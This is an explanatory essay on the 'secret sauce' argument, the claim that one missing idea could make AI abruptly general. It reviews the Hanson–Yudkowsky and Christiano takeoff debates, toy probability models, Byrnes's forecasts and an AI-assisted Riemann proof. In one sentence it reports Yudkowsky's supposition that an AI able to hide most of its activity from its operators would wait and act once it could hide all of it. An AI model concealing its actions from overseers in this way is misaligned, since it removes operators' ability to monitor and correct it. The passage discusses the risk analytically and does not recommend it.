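# The "secret sauce" argument: could one missing ingredient make AI suddenly general?

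## What the argument says and where it came from

According to the "secret sauce" argument, general intelligence, the capacity to do or learn a very wide range of tasks including unfamiliar ones, depends on one idea or a very small number of ideas. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that lacks even one of them would stay limited. Once someone found the last one, a system built around it would become capable across most tasks at once, and AI would leap ahead of its earlier trend. Writers usually call the result artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people can.

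Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), used the phrase "secret sauce" in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) for a view he doubted. The idea is older. Issawiki's page *Secret sauce for intelligence*, which collects arguments on the question, lists other names for it, including "one algorithm", "simple core algorithm" and "lumpy AI progress".

People care about the answer because a jump would leave little time to react. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveys the arguments in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* and links a jump to the chance that one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a technical worry too. Some safety plans have a weaker AI supervise a slightly stronger one, and then repeat the process,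 but a big enough jump would leave the supervisor too far behind to be of use.

### The five premises

It is tempting to treat the whole argument as a hunch about whether intelligence is simple. A jump needs more than simplicity. It needs all of this:

1. Many different tasks draw on a common set of abilities.
2. Those abilities rest on one idea or a few.
3. A system lacking one of these ideas gets little of the benefit of having the others.
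4. Present AI systems lack one.
5. The missing idea will arrive at once, without weaker versions of it already in wide use.

Therefore, when it arrives, capability jumps across most tasks.

Issawiki discusses whether intelligence is a single technology, like a car, or a label for many technologies, like a city. An engineer can specialise in cars, but nobody invents a better city all at once. If intelligence is like a city, and tasks have little in common, a breakthrough could still produce a jump in one field, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but every other field would need its own breakthrough.

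Or suppose the common abilities exist but rest on hundreds of ideas. AI can still become fully general, perhaps soon. A jump also remains possible, because a machine with hundreds of parts can fail to work when just one is missing. The notes on Issawiki argue roughly that if intelligence is simple, there will be a secret sauce, but if it is complicated, there might still be some last essential part. So evidence that AI takes many ideas counts more against a secret sauce than against a jump.

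The argument probably depends most on its premise about nearly complete systems, which is also where the two camps disagree most clearly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* takes a list of missing capacities from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: human-like understanding of language, learning that accumulates, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own mental activity. An AI might perceive well and have every capacity on the list except the last, at which it is mediocre or bad. According to the essay, Christiano would expect this AI to be reasonably capable compared with a complete one, while researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, would expect it to be much less capable. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes the extreme position that general intelligence is binary, so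 a system either has it or lacks it. If Christiano is right about such cases, intelligence might still depend on four ideas, but each would bring an improvement of ordinary size.

Even if intelligence is as simple as the argument's proponents suppose, present systems may already have every insight they need, in which case no new one would cause a jump. AI Impacts notes that the remaining work would then mostly be gathering enough hardware, which people traditionally expect to give smooth progress, though some argue for a jump there too. Some prominent researchers do think something is missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, shortly before he left Meta, as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI just by enlarging large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder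 of OpenAI, who calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says that an age of research has now returned. Neither claims in these remarks that only one idea is missing or that it would work all at once.

The missing idea could also appear early in a form that works poorly. Christiano expected this in a passage he and Yudkowsky later debated (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He reasoned that if generality is very useful, designers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it, so a general but weak system will come first. The idea would then be necessary, but AI would still become general gradually.

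None of these failures would make AI slow or safe. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the question in its title with "Probably". It adds that the book's case for danger requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people, with or without thresholds.

### How to measure a jump

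The word "jump" is vague unless it refers to a specific measure and trend. AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" for a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. If a measure had been rising steadily by *g* points a year, an advance that adds *J* points at once equals *J*/*g* years of past progress.

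AI Impacts gives computer chess as an example of a discontinuity. The chess program ratings kept by SSDF, a Swedish computer-chess association, jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' progress at the earlier rate, though that figure depends on a judgement about where to draw the earlier trend line. The secret sauce argument goes much further than an ordinary discontinuity like this one, which did nothing for translation or driving, because it predicts a jump on most tasks at once.

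AI Impacts sets aside measures that start from zero. Building the first scooter of a new model, for example, raises the number of such scooters from none to one, which is trivial but would count as infinitely many years of progress. A defender of the argument might use this exclusion to argue that true generality will be a new quantity with no history to extrapolate. AI Impacts has a decent answer, which is that a new trait that mattered would also change some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

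A perfectly regular trend on one measure can look like a jump on another, so anyone who reports a jump has to specify the measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the debate, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The people living through it would swear that there had been a discontinuity, even though the IQ trend was regular.

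### Neighbouring ideas

A missing gear is a smaller change than a secret sauce, which is a big idea. It is a minor adjustment that makes a nearly complete design work. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, described such a gear when he wrote of "a few final tweaks to the mind design" turning mediocre solutions into astonishing ones. He drew the idea from comparing humans with chimpanzees, and said that the comparison only lightly suggested such a threshold. He also saw that the image fits evolution badly. Every ancestor of a species had to function, so evolution cannot build a design that depends on a part it does not yet have. Engineers can, which if anything makes a literal missing gear easier to imagine in AI than in the history of life. It would presumably also come with less warning than a big idea, since it would look like another routine change. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It,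 Everyone Dies* suggests two candidates for the gear, long-term memory and continual learning (lasting learning from experience after a system is in use).

It is hard to tell whether researchers already have the ingredient. Christiano wrote in 2018 that they could probably already build AI capable of learning anything given enough time, but did not bother because it would be extremely slow. He left out the supporting argument as too complicated, and Yudkowsky said he could not see where it led. Issawiki raises the possibility that, since evolution found human intelligence by blind search, the automatic search involved in training an AI might find the ingredient too. Researchers could then have it for a while without knowing.

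People who say AI needs a "new paradigm", a new basic approach, also don't say how new it has to be. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* presents the main advances that led to present language models as an evolutionary tree, from neural networks in the 1950s and modern deep learning in 2010 to the transformer (the network design underneath these models) in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A future system that branched off after 2022 would keep nearly everything researchers have now, while one that branched off before 2010 would be a far bigger break. Only something toward the earlier end of that range looks like the secret sauce in the argument.

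"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability. It can be fast without containing any jump, so rapid progress in AI is not by itself evidence for a secret sauce. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, so even his "slow" takeoff means growth about six times as fast as today's. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* would call a takeoff continuous if one pattern of growth, however steep, covers the whole period, and discontinuous only if growth switches to a new pattern.

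The most troublesome confusion is between the secret sauce argument and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI, and the improved AI then improves it further. AI Impacts lists self-improvement separately from the "one algorithm" argument and points out that it is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. Yudkowsky also kept the two apart. In *Hard Takeoff*, he called self-improvement the biggest reason to expect a break with the past, then gave several others. One was an overhang, a stock of existing resources that a new ingredient could put to use. He thought the world had fast computers that nobody knew how to use for thinking, so getting AI right could make all that speed available at once.

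The mechanisms can work together, which makes them hard to tell apart. In a nuclear pile, each neutron that splits an atom releases others. The reaction dies out if each splitting causes 0.999 more on average, but grows without outside help if it causes 1.001. In 2021, Yudkowsky used this comparison to argue against the idea that mediocre self-improvement must come well before great self-improvement. A last ingredient might carry AI over a similar threshold, if one exists. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that self-improvement could equally well start slight and strengthen as AI gets better at research, and that anyone who predicts a sudden start needs a separate reason for it.

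### From 2008 to 2025

The dispute took shape in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson traded posts about whether AI would "foom", their word for becoming more capable very rapidly. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He chose Douglas Engelbart as the nearest real case. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and he saw earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who design them. His team still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anybody. Hanson did not think a few more key insights would have saved it. Most tools, he wrote, also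 need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of builders and users. In his next post he listed things that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, including "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted the list but put the most emphasis on feedback, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

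They met again in 2011 for a debate at the trading firm Jane Street. Afterwards Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, stated the crux well: how "chunky and powerful" are the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general? By his account, Yudkowsky had six reasons to expect big ones. They included the strong correlation between people's different mental abilities, and the invention of science, which brought progress in many unrelated fields. Hanson answered that a correlation can come from a shared resource, such as brain chemistry, without any design feature to explain it. He expected future AI to owe its breadth mainly to a vast stock of knowledge and computing power, and only a little to architecture.

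Two new discussions of the argument appeared on 24 February 2018. Grace (2018) introduced the AI Impacts list in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, explaining that years of argument had changed few minds and that much of the evidence was in private conversations. She noted that Christiano had had the same idea at the same time.

In a section of his essay called "Finding the secret sauce", Christiano wrote that inventions that hinge on one hidden ingredient did not seem common to him, and that past uses of AI had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked those who disagreed for their best examples. Another section, "Universality thresholds", discussed the picture of a weak AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks each year, until it reaches zero and the AI becomes fully general. Christiano thought this picture misleading because designers will sacrifice other things to get generality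 early. The remaining question is whether there is some ingredient without which generality is impossible, however much else designers give up. He thought there was not, and his support was again historical, so much of his case depends on the record of past inventions.

The "One algorithm" entry on the AI Impacts list is based on the idea that people tend to discover a simple technology in few steps, perhaps one, and that each step should be large if the technology is also valuable. It gives three reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. First, evolution found it fairly quickly. Second, the mental moves used in the board game Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires, given some way to handle many more contexts. Third, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and adjustment.

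AI Impacts found the argument weak. Society has invented many simple things, but large discontinuities have been rare, so the chance of one is low even if simple inventions cause more than their share. Claiming that intelligence is simpler than anything invented before would require a strong reason, and AI Impacts knew of none. It would change its view if such a reason emerged and if it also found that very simple innovations tend to cause discontinuities, which earlier searches had missed.

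This is a fair challenge to anyone who reasons from simplicity alone, but a weaker one to the full argument. A simple invention can work passably when half finished. The full argument is about inventions that do almost nothing until the last part is in place, and jumps could be much more or less common among those than among simple inventions in general.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano on 14 September 2021, writing comments on the essay as he read it and then discussing them with him. Asked for examples, he named humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the transformer, and two DeepMind systems, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein predictor AlphaFold 2. More generally, he objected that a forerunner with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability. He granted that the first general systems may well be weaker than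 people, but denied that years of gradual change would follow. He said that Christiano's view required a technology broad enough to double the world economy in four years but too narrow to lead quickly to something far stronger, and that nobody had described one concretely. They disagreed about the odds of a fast takeoff, which Christiano still put at about one in three, according to the Astral Codex Ten account.

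By the mid-2020s, language models had become the obvious route to advanced AI, and the idea of a sudden takeoff from a small project had lost some popularity. Steven Byrnes revived the idea in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025). He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that no one has yet discovered, takes the human brain as proof that one can exist, and predicts a sharp takeoff in one place when someone finds it.

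### What each side should expect to see

In the table, a believer accepts all five premises and a doubter rejects at least one. Some rows separate the two more sharply than others, because a doubter who thinks researchers found the ingredient years ago can agree with a believer about much of the past.

| Kind of evidence | A believer expects | A doubter expects |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A reason why a nearly complete mind achieves little | Partial designs that are already useful |
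| Human evolution | A small change to the brain that raised individual ability on many tasks | Many changes, or gains that came mostly from language and shared culture |
| Past inventions and AI history | Large jumps where a design fails without its last part; a few ideas behind most progress in AI | Mostly small gains; citations no more concentrated in AI than in other fields |
| Ablations (experiments that remove one component) | One component whose loss ruins performance on most tasks | Modest losses, differing from task to task |
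| Abilities during training or with scale | Many abilities appearing together | Abilities appearing at different times, often gradually under a finer measure |
| Correlations between skills | One underlying ability that a single new idea can raise | Several abilities, or one that mainly reflects resources such as computing power |
| Abilities AI is said to lack | A gap that persists, and whose repair improves much else | Gaps that close one by one with little effect elsewhere |
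| Forecasts | Trend lines that fail badly at some point | Trend lines that bend but give fair warning |

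## Reasoning about whether one missing part can cause a jump

Anyone who believes in the secret sauce needs to explain why a nearly complete mind would achieve little. Arithmetic explains part of this, and a simple mathematical model shows how much.

### A task with five parts

Suppose a task needs five sub-skills that each work or fail independently, and the attempt fails if any one of them does. The chance of success is the product of the five skills' success rates. A system with four skills at 0.95 and the last at 0.1 succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, because 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08. If researchers raise the weak skill to 0.95 as well, the system succeeds about 77 per cent of the time, more than nine times as often.

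Nothing so far makes the gain sudden. If the weak skill improves in steps, so does success:

| Weak skill | Success with the other four at 0.95 | Success with the other four at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

Success is proportional to the weak skill, so it jumps only if the weak skill does. In the right-hand column, where the other four skills are only 0.5, the same repair adds about 5 percentage points instead of 69. A missing part therefore becomes more valuable as researchers improve the other parts, even if they make no progress on the missing one.

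A threshold can also appear without any jump in skill, if a task calls on the same skill many times. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system gets each step right with probability *s*. It completes the task with probability *s*¹⁰, which is about 0.001 when *s* is 0.5, 0.11 when *s* is 0.8, and 0.60 when *s* is 0.95. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points. Going from 0.8 to 0.95, half the distance, adds 49. Anyone who looked only at finished tasks would see almost nothing for a long time and then what looked like a breakthrough. (An all-or-nothing scoring rule can create the same appearance in an experiment.)

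But the threshold depends on the task's length. To finish a ten-step task half the time, a system can get at most about 7 per cent of steps wrong. For a hundred-step task, the limit is about 0.7 per cent. If researchers cut the error rate steadily, the system can finish steadily longer tasks, and there is no single moment when all of them become possible.

The ability to notice and repair one's own mistakes is one candidate for a secret sauce that fits this model rather well. A system that gets 80 per cent of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors gets 98 per cent right overall. It completes the ten-step task 82 per cent of the time instead of 11, while its success on a one-step task rises only from 80 per cent to 98. So one added ability improves performance on every long task at once. That ability could still arrive gradually. A system that repaired only half its errors would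 complete the ten-step task about 35 per cent of the time.

### The slightly worse version

Christiano's main argument against a jump is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would already change the world almost as much. He thought designers would accept trade-offs to get a weaker form of generality early, and he expected the best available trade-offs to improve gradually.

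Designers can often make up for a weak skill, but multiplying the five sub-skills leaves this out. Suppose the system that succeeds 8 per cent of the time can make repeated, independent attempts, and its user can tell when one has worked. Ten attempts then give about a 57 per cent chance of at least one success. Eighteen give about 78 per cent, roughly what the repaired system achieves in one attempt. A customer willing to pay eighteen times as much could have had that result before the repair, so for them the repair would mainly lower the price.

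Making more attempts can compensate for a weak skill, but only within limits. It works for a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, and much less well for a business plan. It fails if all the attempts go wrong for the same reason, or if the weak skill is at zero instead of 0.1. Much of the disagreement is about whether a system without the missing ingredient does the task badly or can't do it at all.

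In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky granted that there is usually a forerunner. He gave the example of the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which an hour earlier had been a pile that almost did. But he objected that 19 of the 20 critical insights do not necessarily produce 95 per cent of the effect. This fits the five-skill model, in which a system with four excellent skills out of five fails 92 times in 100.

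He also argued that circumstances can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its activity from its operators would have reason to wait, and then to act once it could hide all of it. Other bottlenecks can also limit an early system's effect. Cutting the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour does little good when nearly all of the delay comes from approval. AI may therefore be close to having large effects even if it has changed little so far.

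These replies show that a near-complete system can be far less useful than a complete one, but not that it will be after designers have spent years getting what they can from the parts they have. Yudkowsky thought that Christiano was taking smoothness as the default and asking only the other side for evidence. That seems fair up to a point. Christiano's argument depends on a particular relation between progress in design and effects on the world, and both men relied on examples rather than deriving that relation from anything more basic.

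### What happens near a multiplication factor of one

In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. After 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks to about one part in 22,000 if *k* is 0.999, and grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. Adding a little more uranium moves *k* smoothly past 1. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses the same example and stresses that nothing new happens to the individual atoms at that threshold.

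So a smooth cause can have two very different results. How sudden the change looks depends on how long a generation lasts. When *k* is 1.001, the population takes about 693 generations to double, which is under a second if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second and nearly 350 years if it is a six-month research project. For AI that improves AI to take off quickly, either *k* would have to rise well above 1 or each round of improvement would have to be short.

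Activity in the pile also increases before *k* reaches the threshold. Below it, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. That total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Someone with a counter would notice the increase if *k* rose slowly enough to leave time for counting. Yudkowsky's warning is strongest if one insight could take *k* from 0.9 to 1.1 in an afternoon, but then the insight itself would account for the jump.

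The comparison with a nuclear pile is also imperfect. In a pile, the uranium sets the multiplication factor and the neutrons multiply, but the neutrons do not add uranium. In the simplest models of self-improvement, intelligence is both what grows and what sets the rate of growth. Each gain makes the next one easier, so growth can speed up without ever crossing a threshold.

Some defenders of a threshold place it at the point where a system can build new concepts out of concepts it made itself. Before that point, an AI would need outside feedback, from experiments or training, to make progress in an unfamiliar field. Afterwards it could continue alone. Crossing the threshold would suddenly change the AI's rate of progress more than its initial ability. AI already benefits from other feedback loops, such as helping researchers build better AI, so a defender also has to explain why the new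 loop would be much stronger. One answer is that existing data may already be enough to determine many discoveries that nobody has made, as it was for programs that predict the shapes of proteins. If there are many more discoveries like that, reasoning alone could produce them faster than experiments could.

### Can money smooth the threshold?

AI Impacts argues that a real threshold in usefulness need not produce a jump in value for money. It imagines that guns are a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel just over 500 metres per second rather than just under, and that existing guns manage only 100. Manufacturers would know that a gun that reached 500 could sell for a hundred times as much, so they would put in effort until producing one cost nearly a hundred times more. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in usefulness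 per dollar.

AI Impacts mentions nuclear weapons as possible support for the argument. They brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it in general.

The manufacturers in the example know what they are trying to buy. So does a company that needs AI to make fewer errors, and it can spend more on computing, training data or checking until the errors fall far enough. A missing idea is harder to buy. A company can pay more people to look for it, but nobody can order a costly, inferior version in advance without knowing what the idea is. Investment should therefore do much more to smooth a threshold that everyone can see coming than one that depends on an unknown insight.

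AI Impacts doubts that reaching human ability would produce a jump, even though an AI slightly better than people could replace them and one slightly worse could not. People vary in skill, and how AI compares with them varies by task, so AI would overtake people at different times for different people and tasks.

### Byrnes's thirty person-years

Byrnes is more specific than Yudkowsky. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts a new AI paradigm that learns roughly as the brain does. He guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. He puts the calendar time at two years or less, and does not rule out that a single training run could be enough. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years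 of research in the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models continue to improve.

Byrnes argues that language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but leaves it unclear how they could get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far above human level takes very little more. People could also improve on a brain in many ways, such as making it bigger or faster, or copying it and merging what the copies had learned.

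Someone arguing in Christiano's style could reply to that last point that designers could use size, speed and copying before AI reaches human-level ability, to make up for whatever the design still did badly.

Byrnes responds by asking what the rate limiter would be. One can reasonably argue that designers would already be using any given ingredient if it were cheap and powerful, so something else must be holding AI back, but he points out that this can't be true of every ingredient. A smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new paradigm do things that are clearly on the way to general intelligence, yet keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He finds this oddly specific and cannot see what the bottleneck would be. He adds that if researchers understood the brain in outline and then got stuck, they would have 100,000 neuroscience papers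 to consult for the details.

Critics have proposed at least two rate limiters, one of which is efficiency. An early version of the new paradigm might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at certain tasks. Byrnes expects that a single gaming graphics card could eventually train a human-level system from scratch. His critics expect that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a card, someone with a huge cluster of chips would train an inefficient version, Christiano's slightly worse one, that could automate much of AI research.

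The number of things left to find also matters. According to one critic, a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took years of research to get from that core to present systems. Perhaps the brain depends on 20 innovations, each hard to discover. Researchers might find a few, build something impressive, and still have most of the work ahead.

Recent experience with language models looks more like this second picture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes most of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, and less of it to breakthroughs such as the transformer. In a note he added in July 2026, Byrnes called the idea of a long tail of improvements somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks the cause is language models' reliance on data and computing power,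 which he does not expect brain-like AI to share.

The critics also expect developers to combine a partly working version of the new method with existing language models, so its arrival would not stand out from the current trend. Byrnes doubts that the combination would be any better than the language model alone. He argues that a person who hears a puzzling remark will often ask what it means, whereas a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat it, and he thinks this habit would get in the way of understanding. The critics answer that developers need only find some worthwhile use for human text, and that people learn a great deal from one another.

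### Evolution and the steam engine

The critics also have a more general argument, based on evolution, that partial versions would be useful. Evolution found the brain's design by local search, keeping small changes that helped. If the design has 20 components, each one probably did some good when it appeared, so a builder who has found 12 of them should already have something useful. The person who made this argument conceded that one component could still account for most of the value, even if all the others helped a little.

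The rejoinder is an analogy with the steam engine. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from a series of cruder machines, all of which ran. Yet someone who took a modern engine apart and copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the final piece was in place. Researchers who copy the brain could likewise have nothing that works until they add the last part, even though every ancestor of the brain worked.

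This is a good defense of Byrnes, whose route to AI depends on understanding the brain. It gives less support to the secret sauce argument in general, because the people who build language models are not copying a finished machine. They are more like the engineers who made the cruder engines, and they abandon designs that do not run. Someone copying an engine can also fill the gap with a makeshift part and get an engine that runs badly.

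Byrnes's own defence requires only that partial versions be unimpressive, not that they be useless. Language models have set a high standard for what impresses people. He thinks a new paradigm will therefore attract little attention or money until it does something that language models cannot, and that it will be almost finished by then.

That makes his figure easier to defend, but it also makes the figure mean less. As language models get better, a rival has to be closer to completion before it stands out, so fewer person-years of work remain at that point. The gap between the best existing AI and superintelligence also shrinks. Going from a first impressive result to superintelligence in thirty person-years would be a giant leap if language models were still mediocre, but a much smaller one if they already did most research. Byrnes expects them to be mediocre. He wrote that they would remain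 ordinary aids to productivity, comparable to programming tools and search engines.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes answered the objection that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it. He pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of eternal fame. The solution might still turn out to be simple, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

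Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof with the company's AI model Claude. No version of the proof written down so far depends on one short idea. Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and finding the right place to apply them, after which Claude supplied tens of further surprising steps. He wrote that the argument contains "an astounding amount of mathematics", far more than he had imagined it would need.

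The first version, written in the proof-checking language Lean, ran to about 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks of it succeeded and that Luke Sernau and colleagues posted a rewritten version five days after the announcement. The rewritten version has about 76,000 lines. Alpöge expects short arguments to follow fairly quickly, so Byrnes's elegant proof may still appear.

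Attempts to shorten the proof for human readers keep meeting the same obstacle. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into fourteen components and finds one hard estimate among them, from which well-understood steps lead to the result. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces its version of the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of a crucial arithmetic bound. So the problem did have a single bottleneck, but getting through it took a great deal of machinery and was most of the work. The missing part was larger than people tend to picture when they argue about a last missing part.

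A weaker result also came first. On 6 October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says this earlier proof used many things people had toyed with but had not managed to put together. Christiano would expect such a forerunner. But it came only 45 days before the full proof, on a problem that had been open for 167 years, which is closer to the sort of warning Yudkowsky had in mind.

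The way people found the proof bears on Byrnes's forecast, although one theorem reveals little about the structure of intelligence. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, which suggests that it did more than retrieve information. If language models can do research of this quality, they may help to find the missing ingredient, if there is one. The number of person-years required would then be a poor guide to how long the research would take, since a company could run thousands of AI researchers at once. Thirty person-years of work might take days, and so might a much larger amount that Byrnes's critics would count as gradual.

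### The overhang version

One can expect a jump without accepting Byrnes's theory of the brain. Present models know more than any person, can work with a very large amount of text at once, and are much faster than people. If they lack just one thing, such as a way to keep learning from experience, the first system to have it would start with all that knowledge and speed, unlike a child. Even a crude version of the new ability might then make it the most capable mind on Earth.

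This is the difference between the two columns of results in the five-skill model, where repairing the last skill helps more when the other four are better. Computing power adds to the stock. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the quantity of hardware adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then round down. At that rate, an ingredient that arrived three years later could be used with about a thousand times as much effective compute.

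AI Impacts considers a similar argument, which it calls "uneven skills". By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when these cars become common. AI Impacts replies that such jumps should then happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People also tend to use a machine's strengths before it can replace them. Drivers already navigate by computer, so navigation will not suddenly improve when cars drive themselves. But AI Impacts admits that people can't use some strengths early, such as a computer's quick reactions, which don't help while a human is driving.

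Speed of thought could be a strength of this kind. If AI does 90 per cent of a research project a hundred times faster than people, and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole project goes only about 9 times faster, because the human part still takes a tenth of the original time. If AI then takes over that last tenth at the same speed, the project goes 100 times faster. The unused speed is a large overhang, and one missing ability could be all that holds it back. If the human share instead shrinks from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 1, the speed-up goes from 9 to 17 to 50 before it reaches 100, which is still fast but gives people warning.

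In the overhang version, the new ingredient can use existing knowledge immediately only if it works with existing models. But then early, clumsy forms of it could probably work with them too, and companies would have every reason to sell those. An ingredient that required a completely new design trained from scratch, as Byrnes expects, would be harder to introduce gradually. It could still use existing chips, but it would not start with what language models know. Byrnes accepts that his superintelligence would not start out knowing everything and would have to look things up, though it would learn very fast. So one ingredient is unlikely to bring both the largest possible overhang and the least possible warning, unless it can be added to existing models yet does nothing until it is complete.

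### Is general intelligence simple?

Some theoretical work bears on the premise that intelligence rests on a few ideas. Solomonoff induction is an elegant theory of universal prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones, but no computer can carry it out. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that no version a computer could run would be equally elegant.

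Legg studied programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least roughly *n*. To prove this, he takes any predictor and builds a sequence by always choosing the opposite of what it predicts next, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its output. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor, which means that every simple predictor fails to learn some simple sequence.

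This result is less of an obstacle to a simple secret sauce than it seems. The proof builds its sequence specifically to defeat a given predictor, and a mind can be general enough to run a company or do physics without being able to predict such a sequence. Legg also measures complexity in bits, not ideas. A short program can meet his requirement if someone supplies it with one very long number, which records how many programs of length up to *n* go on producing digits forever. The predictor can use that number to determine how many candidates to wait for, then discard the ones that do not fit the data. Nobody knows how to compute the number in general, but the method takes only a few sentences to describe. In practice, a trained model can get its complexity from data. Its designers may have needed only a few ideas to write the training program, even though the finished model contains billions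 of learned numbers.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) argues for another kind of complexity. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 constraints that any general intelligence would have to satisfy. One is symbol grounding, the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. An AI researcher might ask whether a model's words connect to anything except other words, while a lawyer might say that an agent without this connection could not serve as a witness or enter a contract. Bakshi began with 30 constraints and merged those that overlapped. He examines six of the 23 in depth and treats the list as provisional.

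The argument borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that the categories of one science often cannot be translated into those of a more basic one, because many different physical arrangements can count as the same thing. Money, for example, can be metal, paper or an entry in a computer. Bakshi holds that the constraints on intelligence likewise belong to separate levels of description, and that progress on one level is not by itself progress on the others. He concludes that no single advance in design can produce AGI.

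The conclusion does not follow from separate levels alone, because one change in the world can affect two things even if their descriptions cannot be translated into each other. A child who learns to read can then follow a recipe and understand a contract, and we can explain this without reducing law to cooking. Similarly, one new learning method might satisfy a dozen of the constraints together. To rule that out, Bakshi would need to show that the constraints require separate engineering as well as separate vocabularies.

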